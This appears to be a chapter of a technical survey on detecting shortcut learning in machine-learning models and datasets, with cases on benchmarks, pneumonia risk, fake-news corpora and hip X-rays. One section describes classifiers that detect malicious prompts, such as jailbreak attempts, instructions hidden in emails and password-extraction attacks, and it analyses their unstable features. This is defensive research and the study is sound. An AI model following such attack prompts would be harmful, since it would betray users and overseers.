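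Brown and colleagues try to limit the first problem by pruning in small steps. They calculate the bias scores, remove a batch of questions with high scores, retrain the diagnostic model on the rest and recalculate the scores. They stop when they have removed a set number of questions or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold.

The bias scores cannot show whether pruning worked, because removing high-scoring questions automatically lowers the average. Brown and colleagues therefore tested a different model, LLaVA-Video-7B, with and without the video, after training it on 10,000 separate questions of the same kind as VSI-Bench. On the full benchmark, it scored 57.1% with the video and 44.7% without it, a gap of 12.4 points. They also removed questions at random to check whether shrinking the benchmark would by itself widen the gap.

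| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions removed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 0% | 12.4 |
| Random removal | 54% | 12.4 ± 0.6 |
| Automatic pruning of 1,000 questions | 19.5% | 12.4 |
| Automatic pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Initial pruned version | 54% | 16.7 |

Brown and colleagues adapted the pruning to individual question types in the initial version, which widened the gap by far more than random removal did. The automatic procedure achieved at best about half of this improvement, and none when it removed only 1,000 questions, even though the average bias score had fallen. Much of the improvement therefore seems to depend on choices that the algorithm does not make by itself. The initial version also has a different mix of questions, because the pruning removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2% of the easy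 ones.

Pruning made the most difference for models that had scored well without the video. For LLaVA-Video-7B before its training on similar questions, the gap widened by only 0.5 points, and for LLaVA-OneVision-7B it narrowed by the same amount.

On MMMU, removing 100 of the 900 questions based on a bias score widened the gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. Random removal gave an average gap of 6.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.6, and some random selections reached 8.75, so the improvement is well within the range of chance. One would expect this if most of the accuracy without images comes from general knowledge, because the scores Brown and colleagues used here reflect the effect of training on the test questions and do not target such knowledge.

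The choice of diagnostic also determines which questions are removed. The language model selected 200 questions from VSI-Bench and the forest selected 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set. *Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation* instead proposes adjusting VSI-Bench scores for factors such as the object category and the value of the correct answer, which substantially changes the ranking of models.

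## Deciding whether a predictive cue is a shortcut

Nearly every cue that lets a partial-input baseline beat chance is suspect, but cues from the complete input are harder to judge. A large weight shows only that a cue helps predict the label in the training data. In a model of film reviews, a popular director's name can have as large a weight as the word "enjoyable". To tell a shortcut from a legitimate cue, an auditor needs information from outside the fitted model, such as knowledge of the task or data from another source.

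### Asthma and the risk of death

In the mid-1990s, several institutions tested machine learning for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models predicted each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the methods produced readable rules, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a surprising one, that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

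Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But a model that used this pattern to decide on admissions could have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

Whether asthma is a shortcut here depends on how the model is used. If a hospital wants to forecast deaths among patients who receive the usual care, the lower risk for asthmatics is correct. If it wants to decide whom to admit, acting on the forecast changes the care asthmatics receive and so breaks the link between asthma and survival. The data and the weight are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can determine whether asthma is a shortcut.

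Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew of ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatics. They decided against using the networks on patients because they could not tell what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, may also receive unusually aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could change the asthma weight by hand to zero or a positive number.

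Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible readable model to data on 14,199 patients. The model adds up a curve for each feature and terms for some pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, and they would remove or edit both terms if an investigation confirmed this.

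Experts noticed the problem with asthma because its weight had the wrong sign. If intensive care had removed only most of the extra risk, asthma would have had a small positive weight, which would have looked reasonable while still understating the danger of sending an asthmatic home. Expert review is therefore best at finding cues that contradict what the experts already believe.

The right correction is also uncertain. If the auditor drops asthma and refits the model, related features such as wheezing and chronic lung disease can take over part of its weight. Setting the weight to zero without refitting avoids this. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit of this kind that gives asthmatics an average risk, and calls it conservative because their true risk may be higher. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a feature for the care that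 patients received, after which asthma would probably raise the predicted risk. But doctors don't yet know what care a patient will receive when they decide on admission, so they would have to enter the same level for everyone.

The experts' explanation may be incomplete. Zein and Erzurum, in *Asthma Associated With Decreased Sepsis Related Mortality*, compared 23,386 people with asthma and 203,603 without it, all hospitalized in the United States in 2012 with pneumonia or one of two other kinds of infection. Those with asthma were less likely to die of sepsis, but they were also less likely to enter intensive care (adjusted odds ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.64 to 0.99). Zein and Erzurum propose that the immune activity involved in asthma helps the body clear infections. Terraneo and Centanni (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, report that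 the 139 asthmatics among 4,079 pneumonia patients were on average nine years younger than the others and had less severe pneumonia when they arrived.

Neither study refutes the explanation from the 1990s, since hospitals may treat asthmatics differently now. But the explanations have different consequences for the model. If asthma itself protects patients, its negative weight is legitimate, and raising it by hand makes the predictions worse. If asthmatics merely arrive younger and less ill, including good measurements of age and severity in the model should remove most of the weight. The strongest reason for editing the weight anyway is that a mistaken discharge can kill a patient, while an unnecessary admission costs money and carries some risk of infection.

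### Comparing matched sentences

Doctors can review 46 features one by one, but a text model may have thousands of words with sizeable weights. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) automate part of the judgement. They call a word genuine if one would expect it to help determine the label, all else being equal. "Spielberg" is spurious by this definition, because it predicts a positive film review only through the popularity of the director's films, and replacing the name would not make a review negative. Gardner and colleagues use a broader definition, counting every informative word as spurious in a test of language understanding.

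They look for natural experiments in the training data. They first fit a logistic regression and keep the words with the largest weights. For each sentence that contains one of these words, they remove the word and use BERT's internal activations to represent up to five words on either side. They then search the other sentences for the most similar context around a different word. In one match, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one. In another, "under the direction of" precedes "spielberg" in one sentence and "kevin" in the other, and both sentences are positive.

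With labels of 1 for positive and −1 for negative, the estimated effect of word $w$ is

$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \ni w} \big(y_s - y_{s^*}\big),$$

where the sum covers the $N$ sentences that contain the word and $s^*$ is the best match for sentence $s$. Suppose that a word occurs in ten sentences, nine of them positive. If five of the ten matches are positive, the labels average 0.8 with the word and 0 without it, so $\tau_w = 0.8$. If nine of the matches are positive as well, $\tau_w = 0$, and the context explains the word's association with the label.

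A poor match makes this estimate unreliable, and Wang and Culotta found that spurious and genuine words can have very similar effects. They therefore had two annotators mark some of the words as spurious or genuine, and trained a second classifier to reproduce these judgements. Its inputs include $\tau_w$, the word's original weight and several measures of how close the matches are. The annotators agreed on 96% of the words. The table gives this classifier's AUC. For the last column, it was trained on the other dataset for the same task.

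| Dataset | Spurious words | Genuine words | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are well above chance, and all the words were strongly associated with a label, so the weights alone would not have separated them easily. The classifier is still far too inaccurate to replace a person. With an AUC of 0.657, it misorders about one in three pairs of a shortcut word and a genuine one. Its scores on the other dataset are more encouraging, because they suggest that an auditor could label words once and reuse the classifier for a similar task.

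Wang and Culotta then removed words from the review classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They tested it separately on sentences in which a spurious word points to the wrong label, such as a negative review that mentions Spielberg, and on sentences in which it points to the right one. The AUC on the misleading sentences rose by up to 20% for film reviews and 30% for book reviews, but it fell by about 20% on the helpful sentences. There were more helpful sentences than misleading ones, so the combined score gradually declined. An auditor who judged the removals by accuracy on ordinary test data would have rejected them.

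The method has two weaknesses that a higher AUC would not remove. First, the label applies to the whole sentence, but the match covers only about ten words. "It's rare to see a movie that" can introduce praise or complaint, so the words that follow may have made the sentence negative. Second, the word classifier relies heavily on how close the matches are. For film reviews, the average similarity of the matches had a weight of 1.3, compared with 0.8 for $\tau_w$. Genuine words tended to have closer matches in these data, but the definition of a genuine word does not require this, so match quality could itself be a shortcut. Wang and Culotta attribute many of the errors to genuine words that were too rare to have good matches.

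### Deleting cues from a fake-news corpus

Matching also requires similar examples with different labels, and some datasets contain hardly any. The ISOT corpus, which researchers often use to train fake-news detectors, has 21,417 genuine articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. No publisher appears under both labels, so any cue to the publisher also predicts the label. Published detectors regularly score above 0.98 on this corpus. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) used linear models to find out why.

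Each article has a subject field, which is "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for genuine articles and one of six other values, such as "left-news" or "Middle-east", for fake ones. A logistic regression given only this field had an F1 score of 1.000. We can recognise this cue as a shortcut without further tests because the field records how someone assembled the collection.

The logistic regression scored 0.9935 using only the titles and texts. The texts still contained "Reuters", which appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Many articles were also duplicates, and 19.4% of the test articles had an exact copy in the training set, so a model could classify those correctly by memorising them. Removing the agency name lowered the score by 0.0049, and removing the duplicates lowered it by 0.0070. With both removed, the score was still 0.9814.

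The agency name is an almost perfect predictor, yet deleting it barely lowers the model's score because other words carry the same information, as with the giveaway phrases in the tribunal summaries. A small drop after deleting a cue is therefore little evidence of whether the cue was legitimate, since it shows only that the score does not depend on that cue alone.

Verma next ranked the single words by the size of their weights and deleted progressively more of them from the vocabulary, along with every word pair containing them.

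| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9814 |
| 10 | 0.9758 |
| 50 | 0.9662 |
| 100 | 0.9600 |
| 500 | 0.9383 |
| 1,000 | 0.9263 |

Verma concludes that the model recognises a style of writing that no list of banned words could remove. The words removed first support this. They include "said" and four weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, and "featured", "image", "getty" and "watch", which are typical of web pages with pictures and videos. None of them has much to do with whether a story is true. The model also needed very little training data, reaching 0.9334 with only 543 articles, and its score changed by only about 0.6 points across nine ways of turning the texts into features.

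The slow decline does not by itself show that the cues are shortcuts. A film-review model might also stay accurate without its strongest words, because people have many ways of expressing enjoyment. A deletion test measures only how redundant the evidence is, not whether it is legitimate. The ISOT result is suspicious because of the kind of words at the top of the list, which a person has to judge. The decline is also less gentle than it looks, since the shortfall from a perfect score roughly quadrupled, from 0.019 to 0.074.

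Deleting a cue is more informative when the auditor has a specific suspicion. For example, the score of 0.9886 without the name "Reuters" refutes the claim that the detector works only because that name appears in the text. If the score had fallen sharply, the auditor would have known that the remaining text held little usable information. Neither result would show that the detector can recognise false statements.

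### Changing the source or the topic

Verma tested whether the rule holds in other circumstances by splitting the same cleaned corpus in different ways. In the ordinary random split, training and test articles cover the same subjects. In the topic split, the model trained on genuine articles about American politics and fake articles from the subjects "News", "politics" and "left-news". It was then tested on genuine world news and fake articles from the remaining subjects. In the date split, the model trained on earlier articles and was tested on later ones.

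The topic and date splits also changed the proportion of fake articles in the test set, which complicates the comparison. These are the results for the linear model with the best validation score:

| Split | Fake articles in the test set | F1 | F1 at the original ratio | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.1% | 0.9905 | 0.9905 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Topic | 11.9% | 0.8067 | 0.9427 | 0.9475 | 0.9872 |
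| Date | 11.3% | 0.9774 | 0.9914 | 0.9964 | 0.9993 |

**Class ratio and lost discrimination.** F1 fell by 18.4 points under the topic split, but much of this fall comes from the smaller share of fake articles. The test set had about 1,310 fake and 9,710 genuine articles. The model caught 95% of the fake ones, or about 1,240, and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the genuine ones, or 530, so only 70% of the flagged articles were fake. Keeping all the fake articles but randomly sampling only 1,530 genuine ones restores the original ratio. The same error rate then gives about 84 false alarms, so 94% of the flagged articles are fake and F1 rises to about 0.943. Verma repeated this sampling 20 times and got an average F1 of 0.9427.

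About 13.6 of the 18.4 points thus come from the ratio. The remaining 4.8 could still be due to a badly placed threshold, the score above which the model calls an article fake. Verma checked this by trying every threshold on the test set. The best one would have raised F1 from 0.8067 to 0.8887 without changing the ratio, but choosing it would have required the test labels.

Average precision does not require choosing a threshold. It sorts the articles from most to least suspicious, calculates what share of the list so far is fake at each fake article, and averages these shares. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, which Verma treats as a true loss of 5.2 points in the ability to tell the classes apart. This overstates the loss, because average precision also depends on the class ratio. When the test set has more genuine articles, more of them can rank above a fake one. AUC does not depend on the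 class ratio, and it fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872. The model therefore lost some ability to tell the classes apart but still ranked the articles very well, placing a random fake article below a random genuine one in 1.3% of pairs instead of 0.05%.

**Why the date split did not expose the shortcut.** After correction for the class ratio, the model did as well on later articles as on a random sample. The later genuine articles still came from Reuters, the later fake ones still came from flagged websites, and neither group changed its style much in the period covered. The link between style and label was therefore the same in both parts of the split, so a rule based on style kept working. This result is not evidence that the rule is sound, because a new test set can expose a shortcut only if it weakens the link that the shortcut depends on. For the same reason, testing the pneumonia network on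 new patients from Mount Sinai and the NIH would not have exposed its shortcut.

The topic split weakened the link but did not remove it. Reuters world news has different names and subjects from its political news, but reporters still write "said" and name the weekday, which probably explains why the AUC stayed so high. Verma does not attribute the loss to topic alone, because the subject values also differ by website section and by when the articles were collected.

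For a more severe test, Verma trained the models on the whole cleaned corpus and applied them to LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The AUC was 0.540 for logistic regression and 0.562 for the linear model in the table. Both models were less accurate than calling every statement true, which would have been right 56.4% of the time. Unfamiliar vocabulary alone does not explain the failure, since every statement contained at least one word in the models' vocabulary.

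The result shows that a high score on ISOT does not carry over to judging short claims, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The average LIAR statement has 18 words and the average ISOT article has 415, so a model that had learned something real about dishonest articles might also fail on the statements. Verma acknowledges this and suggests testing on complete articles from another collection. A corpus with true and false articles from the same publisher, such as unretracted and retracted ones, would be better still because the publisher's style would not predict the label.

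**A larger model.** Verma also trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with 66 million parameters, on the same articles and splits. It did better than the linear model on the random split, with an F1 of 0.9993, and much worse on the topic split:

| Topic split | Linear model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the validation set | 0.9928 | 0.9995 |
| F1 on the test set | 0.8067 | 0.2592 |
| F1 with the best threshold | 0.8887 | 0.8023 |
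| F1 at the original ratio | 0.9427 | 0.6886 |
| AUC | 0.9872 | 0.9654 |

DistilBERT classified about 77% of the genuine world news as fake. Its nearly perfect validation score did not reveal this problem because the validation articles had the same subjects as the training articles. Its average precision on the topic split averaged 0.861 over five training runs with different seeds, and even the best run scored below the linear model. On LIAR, its AUC was 0.569.

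Verma infers that a more powerful model exploits the shortcut more efficiently instead of learning to judge truth. Training on this corpus would not favor judging truth, because a rule based on truth and a rule based on publisher would be equally accurate on every training article. But most of DistilBERT's collapse came from the threshold, as the recovery from 0.2592 to 0.8023 shows, and its ranking of the articles remained good. DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits, which Verma had removed for the linear models. Verma regards this as an advantage for DistilBERT, but punctuation is part of a publisher's style and may have made the shortcut easier to learn. The experiment tested only one architecture, without tuning, so it does not establish that larger models generally behave this way.

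### Refitting without one dataset

A drop in performance on new data shows that something in the model fails to transfer, but not which weights are responsible. When the training data come from several sources, an auditor can look for those weights by leaving out one source at a time and refitting. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) develops a measure based on this method for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules or instructions hidden in an email that an AI system will read.

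Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a model trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after refitting without dataset $i$. The coefficient retention of the feature is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If a weight is 2.0 in the full model and 1.9, 1.8 and 0.1 in three refits, its retention is 0.1/2.0 = 0.05, so nearly all of the weight depended on one dataset. A negative retention means that the weight changed sign in at least one refit, turning evidence for a malicious prompt into evidence for a harmless one. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5.

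Fomin's benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Many contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can predict the label by recognising the dataset, as it can by recognising the publisher in ISOT. A logistic regression on the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset completely.

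To see which weights were unstable, Fomin fitted a second logistic regression on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many. For Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) had a retention below 0.5. For Gemma-3-27B, another language model, the share was 44%. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 flags 14% of the top 50 features, and a cut-off of 0.7 flags 56%. Among Llama's top 200 features, 21 had weights that changed sign in at least one refit.

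Eight of the 14 flagged features were active about as often in harmless prompts as in malicious ones. Fomin calls them pure dataset shortcuts because they mainly indicate where a prompt came from. The other six were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts, so screening features one at a time would have passed them as good evidence. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. Fomin calls these six context-dependent because their connection with the label depends on which datasets are in the mixture.

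Removing all 14 features barely changed the average AUC on held-out datasets, from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features made up for the removed ones, much as the remaining words did in ISOT. Fomin therefore uses retention to diagnose individual weights and does not claim that the flagged features cause the gap between 0.996 and 0.912.

An auditor can apply the formula without an autoencoder, to any linear model over named cues, as long as each label still has examples after one source is left out. ISOT doesn't meet this condition because removing Reuters removes every genuine article. Some false alarms are likely because the measure takes the lowest of 18 ratios, so one unusual refit is enough to flag a feature. A penalty can also move weight between correlated features when the data change.

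A legitimate cue can also have low retention if only one dataset covers the behaviour it indicates. Mosscap, for example, accounts for six flagged features, the most of any dataset, and supplies nearly all of the benchmark's attempts to extract a secret password. Some of these features may reflect the fixed format of Mosscap's prompts, while others may be real signs of this kind of attack. To tell them apart, the auditor has to read examples in which each feature is active.

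High retention doesn't guarantee that a cue is legitimate either, because the same misleading link may exist in every source. If all the hospitals in a study send asthmatics to intensive care, asthma will keep its negative weight whichever hospital the auditor leaves out.

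## Testing whether a neural model relies on the same cues

Once an auditor has identified a shortcut, they still need to test whether a neural network trained on the same data relies on it. Equal accuracy doesn't show this, because a named-cue baseline and a network that are both right 80% of the time may be right about different items. Of the several tests available, the weakest only compares the two models' predictions, while the strongest measures how much of the network's performance remains once the cues no longer predict the label.

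### Agreement beyond accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are often right, so counting their agreements proves little. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, proposed a measure that takes accuracy into account. Let $Y$ be the label, $F$ the network's prediction and $L$ the baseline's prediction. The mutual information $I(F;Y)$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $F$ reduces the uncertainty about the label. The conditional version $I(F;Y \mid L)$ is the further reduction for someone who already knows $L$. The performance correlation is the difference:

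$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L).$$

If the network's prediction adds nothing to the baseline's, the last term is zero and the baseline accounts for all of the network's performance. The table shows two invented networks on 100 items split evenly between two labels. Both networks and the baseline are 80% accurate, with errors spread evenly over the labels.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
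| Both models right | 76 | 64 |
| Only the network right | 4 | 16 |
| Only the baseline right | 4 | 16 |
| Both models wrong | 16 | 4 |
| $I(F;Y)$ | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| $I(F;Y \mid L)$ | 0.029 | 0.182 |
| $\mu_Y(F;L)$ | 0.249 | 0.096 |
| Share of performance explained | 90% | 34% |

A balanced label has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the baseline's prediction reduces this to 0.722 bits. Network A agrees with the baseline on 92 of the 100 items, and they are right on 76 of those (83%), which leaves 0.667 bits. On the eight items where they disagree, each model is right half the time, which leaves 1 bit. The weighted average is 0.693 bits, so network A adds only 0.029 bits of information to the baseline's prediction. Network B agrees with the baseline on 68 items, but their shared answer is right 94% of the time, and network B adds 0.182 bits.

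The baseline "explains" 34% of Network B's performance even though the two models' errors are independent, so this percentage needs a reference point. Nakkiran and colleagues compare the baseline with a random classifier that copies the true label some of the time and guesses otherwise. They set the copying rate so that this classifier has the same mutual information with the label as the baseline.

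Researchers trained convolutional networks on images and compared each one with a linear classifier at the point in training when the network first matched that classifier's performance. When the task was to tell animals from objects in photographs, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance and a random classifier explained 31%. For handwritten digits, the figures were 79% and 52%. For a harder division of the photographs, on which the best linear classifier is only about 58% accurate, the figures were 74% and 2%. For this harder task, the researchers chose the linear classifier by fitting it to the network's outputs, which favours agreement between the two. Even so, the early network behaves much more like a linear classifier than its accuracy alone would imply.

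As training continued, the explained amount levelled off near $I(L;Y)$, which Nakkiran and colleagues interpret as evidence that the network retains what it learned first. This evidence is less convincing because performance correlation, which measures the explained amount, equals $I(L;Y) - I(L;Y \mid F)$. If the network is always right, the baseline adds no information, so the second term is zero and the result is $I(L;Y)$ whatever features the network uses. The measure is informative only for a network that makes a fair number of mistakes.

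Even a high share for such a network doesn't show that it uses the baseline's cues. Severe cases of pneumonia, for instance, might be easier to see on an X-ray and also more common at one hospital. A network that used the lungs and a rule that used the hospital would then correctly classify many of the same patients.

### Items the baseline gets wrong

A more direct comparison uses the items on which the cues fail. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI and MNLI test sets with their hypothesis-only classifier, calling an item easy if the classifier got it right and hard otherwise. They then scored three leading networks of the time, which all received both sentences. The MNLI scores are for the genres in the training data.

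| Network | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

The gaps are 21 to 23 points on SNLI and 24 to 30 on MNLI. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the networks rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The networks don't rely only on these cues, since they score around 70% on the hard SNLI items, about twice what guessing would give.

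The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the split depends on the labels. The hard subset contains only items that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so the classifier scores 0% on it, whereas it would score about 33% on a set without cues. The cues in the hard subset therefore tend to mislead, and mislabelled items also accumulate there.

Wrong labels alone can produce a gap in accuracy between the easy and hard subsets. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong, that the baseline finds the true answer 70% of the time, and that it spreads its mistakes evenly over the other two labels. It will match only 15% of the wrong labels, so about 13% of the hard items are mislabelled, compared with 1% of the easy ones. A perfect network that ignored the cues would then score 99% on the easy subset and 87% on the hard one. This 12-point gap is more than half the gap that the three networks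 showed on SNLI. The assumed error rate is plausible, since Proebsting and Poliak disagreed with about 7% of the SNLI labels they checked.

Auditors can reduce the problem by having people relabel the hard items and then looking at which mistakes the network makes. With three labels, each item has two wrong answers, so if the network's mistakes are unrelated to the hypothesis cues, they should match the baseline's wrong answer about half the time. A much higher rate would be evidence of a shared cue, because a difference in difficulty alone couldn't explain it.

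### Changing the cue alone

Both comparisons use the test items as they are, so an auditor can never rule out that the items differ in some other way. Changing the cue and observing how the network's output responds avoids this problem. Gardner and colleagues did this in a very simplified form for words they had ranked with their $z$-test.

For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest, among words that occur at least 20 times. They gave the network each word on its own, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability of the label over the two inputs. The table shows how much higher this probability was for the high-$z$ words than for the low-$z$ words.

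| Dataset | Label | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | 14.7 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | 12.5 |
| SNLI | Neutral | 7.9 |
| RTE | Entailment | 2.2 |

RTE is another collection of sentence pairs, with roughly a hundredth as many examples as SNLI. Gardner and colleagues attribute the small effect on RTE to this difference in size. But they used different networks, ALBERT for SNLI and RoBERTa for RTE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

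Because the inputs contain nothing else, only the word can account for the shift. However, networks trained on sentence pairs do not normally receive single words, and they may respond differently when a premise could contradict the cue. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they chose single words because automatically swapping words inside real sentences would have produced mostly nonsense.

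Ravuru and Srivastava edited MNLI sentences to remove a cue while preserving the relation between the two sentences. These edits are better evidence about ordinary use, but they take more work, and the study covered only ten cues. The relation has to be preserved because an edit that changes the correct answer should also change the prediction. For example, if "not" is deleted from "the dog is not running" and the network correctly changes its answer, the result doesn't show whether the network relied on a shortcut.

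### Fitting a readable model to the network's outputs

Editing shows that the network responds to a cue, but not whether it gives the cue more weight than the data warrant. To check this, an auditor can fit two readable models with the same features, one to predict the network's outputs and the other to predict the true labels. If a cue's weight differs between the two models, the network's outputs relate to that cue differently than the true labels do.

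Tan, Caruana and colleagues developed this method in *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) for risk scores used by police, courts and lenders. It requires only a dataset with each person's features, score and actual outcome, not access to the scoring system, so it also suits neural networks. They call the two readable models the mimic model and the outcome model. Both are additive models with a curve for each feature, like the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data. For each feature, the researchers subtract one model's curve from the other's and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

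They first tried the method on scores whose workings they knew. One formula for finding weapons in police stops adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. From 126,457 stops with 40 features, the mimic model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features a weight of zero. For another score, the Chicago police had published 16 features and stated that the score used only eight of them. The mimic model gave weight to those eight and none to the rest. The outcome model gave weight to some of the unused features, so those features held information about shootings that the score did not use.

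COMPAS is a proprietary score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The two models matched closely on the effect of previous offences but differed on race. COMPAS assigned more risk to African American defendants, and less to white defendants, than the recorded outcomes supported. The models also differed on the effects of sex and of being under 20 or over 70, although these age groups are small.

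The less accurately the mimic reproduces the score, the less these differences can be trusted. On the ten-point COMPAS scale, the mimic's typical error was about 2 points, and a random forest did no better. Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS uses information missing from the data, so they devised a test. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic and outcome models should make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. A missing feature related to race could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of race, just as an initial "G" took over the weight of "Grace" in Manning's example.

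To compare weights fairly, the auditor must put both targets on the same scale. In Niven and Kao's argument dataset, a network that learned the training frequency exactly would give a candidate with "not" a probability of 0.65, and a regression on these probabilities would find the correct weight of 0.62. But the network would choose that candidate every time, so a regression on its choices would find an infinite weight and make the network appear to greatly overweight the cue. Tan and colleagues deal with a similar distortion by transforming each score, where necessary, so that it rises linearly with the log-odds of the outcome.

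### Matching on named variables

None of these tests measures how well the network would do without the cues. An auditor can measure this by choosing test items in which the named variables no longer predict the label. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) did this for a fracture detector.

One study used 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. A network pre-trained on everyday photographs converted each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, and a logistic regression on those numbers predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The same numbers predicted each of 19 other variables better than chance, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). A named-cue baseline that used only hospital variables, such as the scanner,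 department and priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, well above the 0.78 from the images.

The researchers then built smaller test sets of about 410 X-rays each, half with fractures. They used the same fracture X-rays in every set, but chose non-fracture X-rays that resembled them more closely each time.

| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
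| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The random selection shows that using fewer X-rays did not cause the decline. In the fully matched set, the detector performed no better than chance, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.58. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the detector based its predictions mainly on the patient and hospital variables.

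Matching could make the task harder for any detector, because it can remove legitimate evidence along with the shortcut. For example, if a badly displaced hip leads a doctor to mark an order as a priority, matching on priority would also remove some of the evidence visible on the X-ray. The researchers partly guarded against this by using only variables known before the X-ray was taken, but a doctor can see a deformed leg before ordering the X-ray.

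They also ran the matching on an existing hip-fracture detector by Gale and colleagues, which had an AUC of 0.99 on both the random and the fully matched set. So matching does not necessarily ruin the performance of a model that can detect fractures. However, this second dataset had fewer variables to match on, and the result does not rule out that the detector relied on cues nobody recorded.

This finding matters for doctors who combine a network's output with what they know about the patient. If the network has already picked up the patient's age from the image, a doctor who also considers age counts it twice, much as naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice when given two identical rain sensors. When Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image prediction with patient data as if the two were independent, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from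 both together.

### Why an easy cue can win

In *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!* (2023), Puli and colleagues argued that standard training can favour a shortcut even when the training data also contain a cue that is always right. Their explanation concerns the margin, which is how far the model's score for an example lies on the correct side of zero.

In an invented set of 100 examples with labels +1 and −1, a reliable feature always equals the label. A shortcut feature has size 3 and has the same sign as the label in 99 examples, but the opposite sign in one. Each example also has its own feature of size 3, such as a name that occurs nowhere else.

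A weight of 1 on the reliable feature gives every example a margin of at least 1, and the squared weights sum to 1. But the smallest sum that achieves this margin is only 0.35, with weights of about 0.35 on the reliable feature, 0.21 on the shortcut, 0.42 on the private feature of the one exception, and tiny weights on the other private features. The model in effect memorises the exception and relies mainly on the shortcut for everything else. On a new example in which the shortcut points the wrong way, the score is $0.35 - 3 \cdot 0.21 = -0.28$, so the model misclassifies it.

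Gradient descent tends towards this solution. When a linear model can classify all its training examples correctly, maximizing the likelihood makes the weights grow without limit, but their proportions approach those that give the largest margin for their size. Training with an L2 penalty leads to the same proportions as the penalty approaches zero. A feature's size therefore matters as well as its reliability, so a shortcut that strongly changes the whole input has an advantage over a subtle legitimate cue. In the hip X-rays, the scanner model was the best predictor of the largest source of variation in the network's 2,048 numbers, accounting for 59% of it.

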